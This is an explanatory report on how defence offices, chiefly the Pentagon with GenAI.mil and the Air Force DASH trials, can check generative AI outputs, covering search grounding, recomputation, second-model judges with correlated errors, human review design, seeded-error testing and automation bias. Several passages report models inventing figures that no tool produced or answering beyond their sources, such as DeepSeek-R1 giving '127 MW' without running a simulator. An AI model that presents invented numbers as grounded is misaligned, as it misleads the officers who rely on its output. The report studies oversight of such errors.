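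At the students' pace of five minutes a claim, a report with 40 factual statements would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes to check. An office short of time could check every name, number and conclusion that affects a decision, then check a sample of the rest. Some checks on code are faster because a program can confirm that every package and function in the code exists.

### Does search grounding reduce hallucinations?

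Search grounding is retrieval that draws on web search results. In its announcement launching GenAI.mil, the Department of War said Google Search would dramatically reduce hallucinations and "ensure outputs are reliable". A large drop in hallucinations would not be enough to make outputs reliable if the remaining error rate were still too high.

The results from Fan and colleagues support the claim that web search greatly reduces the rate of failed claims. They asked several models 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with follow-up questions. About 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed the check without web search, and about 30% failed with it. For GPT-5.2 with search, the rate was also around 30%. Halving the rate is a substantial improvement, but an office could hardly call the output reliable when nearly a third of its claims fail.

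The questions were deliberately difficult, and a true statement with the wrong citation also counted as a failure. Failure rates are much lower on easier questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with search on a set of short factual questions, and some of the remaining errors may come from mistakes in the test itself. Suppliers have since replaced these models, so the comparison between results with and without search is more useful than the exact rates.

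The lunar study found a similar effect with a model that retrieved mission documents instead of web pages. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could use the route planner but not the documents, 72.6% of its claims were supported. With both, 90.9% were supported, which cut the unsupported share by two-thirds. Even at that rate, an answer with ten independent claims would be fully supported only about 39% of the time. Most of the unsupported claims were about planner features that the documents didn't explain.

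That last result is relevant to the Pentagon because Google Search is unlikely to find a unit's current fuel stocks or maintenance records. None of these studies tested Gemini for Government, the version on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon has offered no measurement of its own. The evidence makes the Pentagon's claim of a reduction plausible, at least for questions that public web pages can answer, but it does not support the claim that search ensures reliability.

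The Pentagon could test both claims by asking the same questions with search switched on and off, then checking every answer against a trusted record. It should include some questions whose answers are not in the available documents, which *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls "knowledge-gap canaries". A model that answers one has gone beyond its sources, even if the answer is true. For example, a unit could ask for the last inspection dates of 100 trucks after removing those dates from the documents. If the model gives a date for 12 of them, it has answered without support from the documents 12% of the time.

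### Recalculating numbers

Software can check numbers more directly, by recomputing them without using the model's text. The lunar assistant's planner produced a route of 20.15 hours, which left a margin of 3.85 hours under the 24-hour limit. GPT-5.4 gave this margin correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 added that one part of the route contributed 1.4 hours of the margin, a number that came from none of the tools. Subtracting 20.15 from 24 would confirm the 3.85-hour margin but would not reveal that the 1.4-hour figure was invented, so every number in an answer needs its own check.

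A model may also skip the calculation altogether. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an AI agent that uses electrical simulators to work out how much power a new connection to the grid can carry. When asked about one connection point, the model DeepSeek-R1 answered "approximately 127 MW" without running the simulator, more than 30 times the verified limit of 3.9 MW.

The researchers responded by directing such questions to the right tool and checking the finished answer for numbers that no tool had produced. They then detected no unsupported numbers with the prompts they tested, but acknowledge that this is no guarantee. A fuel-planning unit could similarly have a program copy the result from the spreadsheet into the report, so that the model never writes the number.

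Recalculation does not help if both methods use the same wrong input. If the vehicle register lists 0.35 litres per kilometre instead of 0.4, the model and the spreadsheet may both give 4,900 litres, and the convoy will be 700 litres short. A better second method would use different evidence, such as how much fuel the same trucks drew from the depot for their last journey. The two answers won't match exactly, so the unit should decide beforehand how large a difference requires an explanation.

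### Asking a second model

A second AI model can check almost any output, including text that nobody has time to trace to its sources and plans that no formula can check. The check is less useful the more often both models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

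This also distorts the scores that models give each other. Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers to grade other models. The strong models overrated less accurate models, because an answer that repeated the judge's mistake counted as correct. They underrated more accurate models, because a correct answer counted as wrong where the judge had made a mistake. An office that uses its best model to grade a cheaper one could therefore underestimate the cheaper model's error rate.

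Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases with known verdicts. The models were right 91–93% of the time. However, they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A correlation of 0 means one model's errors do not help predict another's, and 1 means they always coincide.

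Hossain and colleagues estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides with this formula:

*effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For the three models, the result is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. By this measure, the Air Force's suggestion of using several models for "a first, second and third opinion" would provide the equivalent of about 1.4 independent opinions. The formula measures how much information the votes contain, so it doesn't directly predict how often a majority will be right. On a different set of 300 cases about safety, a majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the models' individual average of 71%.

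Large panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task similar to checking a claim against a source. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation of independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

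Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Even so, agreement among nine models should reassure an officer much less than agreement among nine people who had each checked different evidence.

Checking an output with a different type of AI may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) found that chatbots repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model. It covered only two such models, too few to generalise from. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by adding five small, less accurate models to six leading ones, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate on the 400 cases than the three leading models from different companies.

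Models also differ in how well they judge answers. The lunar researchers labelled 50 answers by hand and compared their labels with two models' verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 matched their labels 87.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 50.0%, which was slightly lower than expected by chance. The researchers still used GPT-5.4's verdicts to score Claude's answers, so their finding that GPT-5.4 gave better-supported answers than Claude is weak.

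A second model is more useful if it has to find a passage in a source document than if it relies on its training. Results from Fan and colleagues suggest that a model working this way can come fairly close to human agreement. The unit can then send a person the cases where the second model disagrees with the output or finds no passage, and check a sample of the cases where it agrees.

The unit should also measure what the second model adds to the checks it already has. Suppose testers seed 100 errors in a batch of fuel reports. The spreadsheet catches 80, and the second model, working alone, also catches 80. Of the 20 errors that the spreadsheet misses, the model catches only 8. Its detection rate as a second check is therefore 40%, and the unit should use that figure to estimate how many errors will get through.

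## Setting up human review

A second model can send its doubtful cases to a person, but someone has to decide how that person handles them. Engineers say a system has a human in the loop when a person must approve an output before it takes effect. TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* reports that Pentagon staff are supposed to review AI-written content before submitting it. Each office must still decide who reviews the content, what they compare it with and how long they get.

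An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), on AI for the Pentagon's legal work, would require "human review, judgment, and approval at each material decision point". For a fuel estimate, these points might run from the list of vehicles to the finished figure. Someone who sees only the finished figure may not notice that the model left out six trucks. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) similarly advises software developers to have AI work in small steps that people can control and review.

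### Choosing reviewers

A reviewer needs to know the subject well enough to notice what is missing. An officer who has planned convoys would question a figure of 4,600 litres for 40 trucks, while a good proofreader without that experience might only correct the units.

Reviewers also need the authority to reject an output, and the unit needs a fallback for when they do. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) quotes Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, on an understaffed team that owed Congress a report. He told the team to use GenAI.mil and do its best, because he was not going to tell Congress there would be no report. Reviewers can't really reject a report that has to go out whatever its contents. The office could agree beforehand to send it late, or to send a shorter version that staff wrote themselves.

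Finally, reviewers should gain nothing from a quick approval. About a week later, Glassman's team told him the report was the best they had written in five years. They may have been right, but they were judging their own work, and Glassman says staff are under pressure to use the tool. A review from another office would be more convincing, provided that office doesn't rate its staff by how many documents they approve.

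### What the reviewer does

The order of the steps matters:

1. Read the task and the source documents, but not the AI's output.
2. Write down a rough answer, or the facts that a good summary would have to include.
3. Open the output and compare it with these notes.
4. Trace the claims to their sources, recompute the numbers, and check that the output answers the question and contains nothing its readers may not see.
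5. Approve, correct or reject it, and record the reason in a sentence.

Writing an answer first helps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. It also makes omissions easier to notice, because a reviewer who has already written "brake failures, 3 trucks" will look for them in the maintenance summary. The reviewer should have every source the task calls for, since a model won't cite a document it overlooked. If a decision is due in ten minutes, the reviewer may have time to write only one number, but even "about 5,500 litres" would be enough to catch a model's estimate of 4,600.

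When the reviewer and the person who asked for the output disagree, the output stays on hold while they look for evidence that settles the matter. If they find none, the decision goes to a third person whom the unit named in advance. Averaging their estimates is a bad idea. If one is 4,600 litres and the other 5,600, the average of 5,100 is probably wrong too.

With two reviewers, the unit also has to decide whether one objection is enough to stop an output. If each reviewer catches 75% of errors and their misses are unrelated, about 6% of errors get through when either can block an output, compared with about 44% when both must object. Letting either reviewer block also holds up more correct outputs, which is reasonable for spacecraft commands but probably not for memos.

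### Reviewing everything, a sample, or what software flags

A unit can have one person approve every output, review a random sample, review only the outputs that software flags, or give every output to two people who work separately. Suppose the unit generates 600 outputs a day, of which 3%, or 18, are wrong. A reviewer spends five minutes on each output and catches 75% of errors. The software flags 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones.

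| Design | Review hours per day | Errors caught, out of 18 | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person approves every output | 50 | 13.5 | Intelligence summaries, and plans that have also passed a separate calculation |
| Random sample of 10% | 5 | 1.4 | Memos and other work that the office can easily correct |
| Flagged outputs only | 3.6 | 10.8 | Large volumes of similar items, such as images or maintenance entries |
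| Two people review every output separately, and either can block it | 100 | 16.9 | Outputs that could kill someone or lose a spacecraft |

The office reviews a 10% sample of outputs to measure the error rate, so that it knows when it needs a stronger check. Sampling is a poor way to catch individual errors, because nobody looks at the other 90%.

Reviewing only flagged outputs looks like the most efficient option. It catches 80% as many errors as reviewing everything, in about 7% of the hours. But reviewers don't see errors the software fails to flag. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described a use of this kind in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), the transcript of a public event. AI would search decades of satellite images and point out anomalies to analysts, which he suggested would make them ten times as effective. If the software missed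 a missile launcher, the analysts could find it only by also checking some of the unflagged images.

The unit in the example could also review a random sample of 60 unflagged outputs a day. So few unflagged outputs contain errors that the sample would include one only every two or three days. It would take months to learn whether the software still catches 80% of errors, so planting known errors is a quicker test.

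### How many reviewers it takes

*reviewers needed = outputs per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60*

Over an eight-hour day, 600 outputs come to 75 an hour. If each review takes five minutes, the unit needs 6.25 people reviewing continuously. If each person spends 45 minutes of every hour on reviews, the unit needs 8.3 people, so it should assign nine.

Nine people can then review 81 outputs an hour, barely more than the average number arriving. If 120 came in during one hour, 39 would have to wait, and the team would take another six and a half hours to clear the backlog because new outputs would keep arriving. A unit that expects busy periods needs either more reviewers than the formula gives or outputs that can wait.

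If the unit had only four reviewers, they could keep up by cutting each review to 2.4 minutes, and the unit could still claim that a person approves everything. It would be more honest to limit the model to the 36 outputs an hour that four people can check properly, or to review only a sample of the least important ones.

A whole department cannot assign separate reviewers to every output. Michael said at the Hudson Institute event that 1.5 million people in the department use AI every day. If each produced one output a day, five-minute reviews would occupy about 15,600 people full time. Even with half a million daily users, the lower estimate that another official gave in September, they would occupy about 5,200. For most office work, the person who asked for the output will have to check it.

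### The report that went from 200 hours to five

The Pentagon's best-known example of time saved is a report to Congress. At the Hudson Institute event in June 2026, Michael said that someone could load all the papers into GenAI.mil and have a draft in five hours, instead of using "200 hours of staffing time". He didn't name a report or say how much of the five hours was spent on checking. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, considers the quality of the work unproven, and the Pentagon did not respond to her request for comment. The figure is an official's claim, and Michael may have meant it only as an illustration.

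A model can write a long draft in minutes, so people could spend most of the five hours checking it. Suppose they need one hour to collect the documents and prepare the request. At five minutes a claim, they could check 48 factual claims in the other four hours. A report that used to take 200 hours probably contains many more. Checking 200 claims would take nearly 17 hours, and reading the sources to find what the draft omitted might take another three. With the hour of preparation, the total would be about 21 hours, which is still almost 90% less than 200.

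If the claim is roughly right, the department has the staff time for a thorough check. Rogelberg says Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. Spending 21 hours on each report instead of five would add about 22,400 hours a year, or the work of roughly 11 full-time staff.

Five minutes may not be enough to check a claim. News coverage of these same reports shows how a small error can get past a quick check. TechRadar attributes the instruction to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can" to Michael, but in April DefenseScoop had quoted Glassman saying the same words to a single team. A reviewer who searched for the quotation would find that it was genuine, but would have to read the DefenseScoop article to see that TechRadar had probably named the wrong speaker.

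When asked about hallucinations at the event, Michael replied that there were risks in everything and pointed to training and written policies. About 50,000 people had taken an hour-long course with Google, roughly 3% of the 1.5 million users he claimed. He compared the policies to the rules for web browsers, which control what staff may look up but don't help anyone judge whether the result is true.

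Glassman doubts that every efficiency gain will have "cold, hard metrics", and compares the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers. He may be right, but errors are easier to count than gains, because an office can have outsiders trace every claim in 20 finished reports and then publish the result.

Congress may want to know which reports to examine in this way. Jacobs (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed that every Pentagon report or briefing to Congress disclose whether and how staff used generative AI to prepare it. The amendment would not require the Pentagon to disclose how anyone checked the result.

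### Measuring the review with seeded errors

A review can follow all these steps and still miss many errors. To find out how many, a unit can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs. Software engineers have proposed this method since at least the early 1970s.

Someone other than the reviewers takes outputs that the unit has already verified and puts a single mistake in each. In a small unit, whoever handles quality assurance may do this. The mistakes should range from trivial to dangerous and include omissions as well as false statements. The reviewers know that the unit does this, but not when. Each altered output carries a hidden identifier so that software can stop it from leaving the unit, even if a reviewer approves it.

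Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of 40 seeded errors. Their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 86%. If they also found 12 real errors in the same period, the unit can estimate how many real errors there were:

*real errors in total ≈ real errors found × seeded errors planted ÷ seeded errors caught*

This gives 12 × 40 ÷ 30, or 16, so reviewers probably missed about four more. If the true detection rate were 86%, they would have missed about two, and at 60% they would have missed eight. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take nearly 300 seeded errors. A unit can plant these over several months, since planting them all at once would make reviewers unusually careful.

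The estimate fails if the seeded errors are easier to find than the real ones. They often are, because people think of obvious errors first, such as a truck that weighs 90 kilograms. If the reviewers catch 75% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the real ones, the 12 real errors they found are out of about 30, so they missed about 18 rather than the estimated four.

*SEEDED FAULTS AND THEIR LOCATIONS DESIGN* identifies making seeded errors realistic as the key difficulty with error seeding in software testing, where engineers have not used the method widely. Some evidence suggests it is possible. For *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, researchers took 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one seeded error each. They judged how hard an error was to find by how long the program ran before it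 failed. Both the seeded errors and the programs' original errors varied widely in difficulty. But failures in a running program are different from false sentences in a report, so a unit has to test its own seeds.

The best source of realistic mistakes to plant is the unit's own record of corrections. If the model once left out trucks because a register had two pages, the tester can recreate that mistake with another register. Errors found only after approval are especially useful because reviewers have already missed them once. The unit should also count how often reviewers reject outputs already verified as correct, since a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect detection rate.

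Comparing the findings of two reviewers who work separately gives another estimate of how many errors remain, without seeding. Suppose Ana finds 12 errors in a report, Ben finds 10, and eight are the same. Ben found eight of Ana's 12, so he seems to catch about two-thirds of errors. If his 10 are two-thirds of the total, the report has about 15 errors. Together they found 14, so about one is left. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both reviewers to spot.

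The unit could also ask reviewers how much they think they caught. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001), on deciding when to reinspect a software document, cites a study in which inspectors' estimates of this had a median relative error of zero. Individual estimates could still have been far off, because large overestimates and underestimates can balance out. The paper recommends using objective criteria as well.

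### When review becomes a formality

A unit can often tell from its own records that people have stopped reviewing and are only approving:

- **Reviewers approve almost everything.** If 3% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 75% of those, they should reject about 22 in every 1,000, plus some false alarms. An approval rate of 97% is therefore no cause for concern, but 1,000 approvals in a row would be. The expected rate depends on the task, so the unit has to estimate the model's error rate before it can interpret this number.
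- **Reviews are too short.** Reading a 2,000-word report takes about eight minutes at 250 words a minute, without opening a single source. If half the approvals come within 90 seconds, most of those reviewers can't have read the report.
- **Rejections have no effect.** The office sends the output anyway, or gives it to a more agreeable reviewer, or corrects the same mistake every week without asking why the model makes it.

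The first two signs can mislead. An experienced officer may need only a minute to review a short fuel estimate, and a reviewer who knows that reviews are timed can leave the document open without reading it. Catching seeded errors is harder to fake. If approval times fall by half but reviewers still catch 30 of 40 seeded errors, they have probably become more efficient.

If reviewers fall short while checking 75 outputs an hour, the unit should first reduce the number of outputs or add reviewers, then measure their performance again. Telling reviewers to concentrate is unlikely to help with that workload.

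### Is human review a "sticking plaster"?

Some people in defence think that even well-run human review shouldn't be relied on. Stuart Nelson of the innovation company Plexal makes this case in *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a blog post for the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). He calls human review a "temporary and necessary" safeguard that cannot secure military AI by itself.

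Nelson's main argument is that people may not be able to respond in time as systems begin to assess, decide and act by themselves. He also argues that reviewers can't catch faults that are hidden from them. An opponent may have altered the data before it reached the model, or a sensor may be sending false readings, and the output can look normal either way. The explanation a reviewer reads may also come from an AI system, so it can hide the fault too. Nelson wants developers to build systems that withstand such conditions, test them continuously under realistic stress, and have them refer a decision to a person only when it truly matters.

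Speed matters even more under the Pentagon's plans. Michael told the Hudson Institute audience that writing orders in a conflict takes several weeks, and that he wants to do it in an hour. If an order contained 60 factual claims, checking them at five minutes each would take one person five hours. Five people could divide the claims and finish in an hour, but the order would then take two hours instead of one, and somebody would still have to judge whether the plan made sense as a whole.

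The best reply is that Nelson's argument defeats human review only as the sole safeguard. He largely accepts this, since he wants to keep review as one part of a broader system. The other parts also depend on human judgement. Someone has to decide what counts as a realistic test, where to set a safety limit, and which decisions matter enough to refer. If the software chooses what to refer, it makes the same kinds of mistakes as any flagging system, and people have to check a sample of the decisions it did not refer.

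Nelson also writes that review works well where the risk is low and the pace is slow. The pace seems to matter more than the risk. Driving a rover on Mars is a high-risk task, but Perseverance's drivers had time to review Claude's route and correct it. Nelson gives no error rates for human review or for the systems he hopes will reduce the need for it, so it is too early to call review temporary.

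If reviewers only correct each output and pass it on, the cause of the errors remains. Suppose the fuel reviewers find trucks missing from five estimates in one month. If they only add the trucks back, they will be doing it again next month. When they also tell whoever maintains the system why they rejected the estimates, that person may discover that the software reads only the first page of the vehicle register, and can fix it.

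## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The staffing examples above assumed that a reviewer catches 75% of errors. Real reviewers may catch more or fewer, depending on the task, the model and how sure they are of their own judgement. The US Air Force has run the best-known trials of AI planning tools, but its published results describe the plans without reporting how well people checked them.

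### What reviewers face in military planning

The Air Force calls these trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In DASH-2, held in July 2025, six company teams and one team of military programmers had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the developers first watched battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, do the job without AI. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools.

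Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the trials, said the tools produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds. Staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the tools were about 400 times faster per plan. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, put the gain at only 16-fold. The two officers may have measured different things.

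The tools can write plans much faster than people can check them. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at two minutes each would take 200 reviewer-hours. At the same rate, the 10 plans generated in eight seconds would take 20 minutes to check, longer than staff needed to write three of their own.

The tools also ranked their solutions, so a crew could check only the top three for each problem, which would take two hours for all 20 problems. But the crew would then rely on the tools' ranking to choose which plans to read, and would miss a better plan ranked fortieth.

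Claude said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and that the mistakes were subtle. In his example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the AI proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for cloudy weather. The tool had failed to take the weather into account, but every statement in the plan could be true, even though the headline calls such mistakes hallucinations. A reviewer who traced each claim to its source might therefore approve the plan unless they knew how clouds affect infrared sensors.

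Ohlund described the software's error rate as "commensurate with human error". About 70% of one vendor's recommendations were valid, and he said a single fix would have raised this above 90%. At a 70% rate, about 1,800 of every 6,000 solutions would be invalid.

### A 97% success rate and its caveats

DASH-3, held in September 2025, required complete courses of action. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of those made by people. People typically took about 19 minutes. However, the conditions favoured the tool.

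Ohlund explained some of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put the crews under stress. The crews had about 20 pages to read beforehand and often forgot or misremembered details. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for it. The 97% comes from one of six tools, picked after the results were in, and Ohlund said none of the six was ready for operational use.

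The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. DASH-3 is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making the mistake Claude described two months after DASH-2. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, but Henley doesn't report how many outputs they checked. If they had checked 100, the true hallucination rate could still have been as high as 3%.

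It is also unclear how far these results apply to generative AI. The Air Force asked that the companies remain anonymous, and its accounts of the trials do not identify the kind of AI in each tool. Henley mentions precautions against hallucinations in large language models, so some tools may have used these models. Others could have used conventional optimisation software, which makes different mistakes. Nearly all the figures come from the Air Force, which is developing the tools, although DefenseScoop observed part of DASH-2.

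In May 2026 the Air Force connected several tools in a larger trial called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Different companies' tools could handle different steps.

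A mistake at one step can carry over to the next. If three tools were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three steps would be right 73% of the time. At 97% each, the figure would be 91%. A reviewer who saw only the finished plan would have to work out which step had gone wrong.

One captain at MASH said his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. That leaves about 10 minutes for each, including any checking. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). The Air Force held another DASH in July (U.S. Air Force, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, 2026), where researchers collected data on workload (ExecutiveGov, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

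These published results measure speed and the quality of plans, not how many errors reviewers caught. A future trial could plant errors in some plans and count how many the crews catch. The participants at MASH were already "expert evaluators" of the tools' logic, so the Air Force would not need to recruit anyone new.

### Accepting wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment on what people do when an adviser is wrong, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Software decided at random whether the advice was right. In control trials, participants received no advice.

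Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer on harder images, and 1.7 points more likely if the survey described the AI as extensively tested. They were about 1.1 points less likely to switch for each extra practice round, out of five, that they had answered correctly. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with none, but those with the most knowledge relied on it less.

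However, changing an answer was not always a mistake, because about half of the advice was right. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, because they could barely tell the aircraft apart. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice images right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the 2022 survey's experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main test used the easier images, where a careful participant could check the AI's advice against a guide.

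The cadets changed to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Even so, the cadets did not necessarily catch the other 91.7% of errors, since some had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them. A better measure would be the share of right answers that wrong advice overturned. Cadets got 77% of the practice images right and the public 52%. If those rates carried over, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's.

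Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrusted the AI more often than they trusted it too much. The 45% figure looks too high. With 236 cadets, five easier images and an AI adviser about 44% of the time, there would have been about 519 trials with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they analysed 516, so they seem to have kept nearly all the trials with AI advice. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

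The gap between cadets and the public on wrong advice is more convincing, and it remained after the statistical adjustments. West Point's training, the kind of person who gets into West Point, or the three years between the surveys may explain it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the survey described the adviser as well tested, even though the description had no connection with the adviser's accuracy. A supplier's false claim that a tool is well tested could mislead an officer in the same way.

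Both experiments measured only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice. They did not measure failures to act because a system raised no alarm, which may matter more for an analyst who looks only at satellite images that software has flagged. A ten-second choice between two answers is also much simpler than reviewing a plan with 60 claims.

### People and AI together

Catching errors is useful only if it improves the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as in most human review.

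Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gain was 0.64 and the loss was 0.23, both in Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

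Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of tests that used the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. In one study, participants recognised many of the AI's mistakes about birds, but they were almost guessing about the hotel reviews and were often wrong when they overruled the AI on them.

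These experiments mostly predate modern chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. That could have meant the problem was disappearing.

A newer analysis limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, suggests otherwise. It draws on 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. People working with generative AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on 171 measurements, about 9% of the total, from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 result, so it doesn't show that the loss has grown.

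AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step and had a model from another family check more. They acknowledge that the project needs larger independent audits, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The results combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they don't measure how often reviewers catch errors.

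The DASH figures fit this pattern only partly. In DASH-3, the best tool beat the crews by a wide margin, and a person's final decision tended to make results worse in that situation. But the Air Force has published validity figures only for crews alone and for the best tool alone, not for the plans that crews approved after using it, so it is unclear whether their review helped.

### Why some errors are harder to catch

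Rare errors are a particular problem for human reviewers. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 97% of a tool's plans are valid, a reviewer would see a bad one about once in every 33 and would have a 22% chance of seeing none in 50. A reviewer who approved every plan without reading it would be right 97% of the time.

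A more accurate tool can be the better choice even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose reviewers catch 75% of the invalid plans from a tool whose plans are 70% valid, but trust a 97% valid tool so much that they catch only 30%. For every 1,000 plans from each tool, reviewers would miss 75 invalid ones from the first and 21 from the second. A falling detection rate is a reason to add another check, but not to choose a less accurate tool.

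In the aircraft experiments, about half the advice was wrong, and participants saw it for only a few minutes. The results therefore don't show how an officer would behave after six months with a tool that is nearly always right.

Time pressure probably makes detection worse too, but the aircraft experiments can't isolate its effect because their difficulty settings changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden. In DASH-3, crews forgot parts of their briefing when they had to plan quickly, which suggests one way time pressure could cause harm. A reviewer who has forgotten the commander's instructions won't notice that a plan contradicts them. Keeping those instructions and the weapons' limits on one page beside the plan would help and take almost no effort.

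Reviewers' expertise helps when it covers what the AI has produced. In DASH-2, Air Force battle managers had to consider Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers and satellites. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. He would presumably find it hard to notice when a tool used one of them wrongly. No single reviewer completely understands plans that combine many kinds of forces, which are the plans the tools are most attractive for.

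Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, prefers to begin with narrow uses of AI, where he says operators can have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Another option is to split the review of a plan among specialists. A missile officer checks the batteries, a space officer checks the satellites, and one planner checks whether the parts work together. This takes more people, but each reviews something they know.

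Fluent prose may also make errors harder for reviewers to notice. An awkward or vague sentence in an officer's report can show where the writer lacked facts, but a language model can write invented claims as smoothly as well-supported ones. The aircraft experiments can't measure this effect because the advice was a single recommendation, not a page of text.

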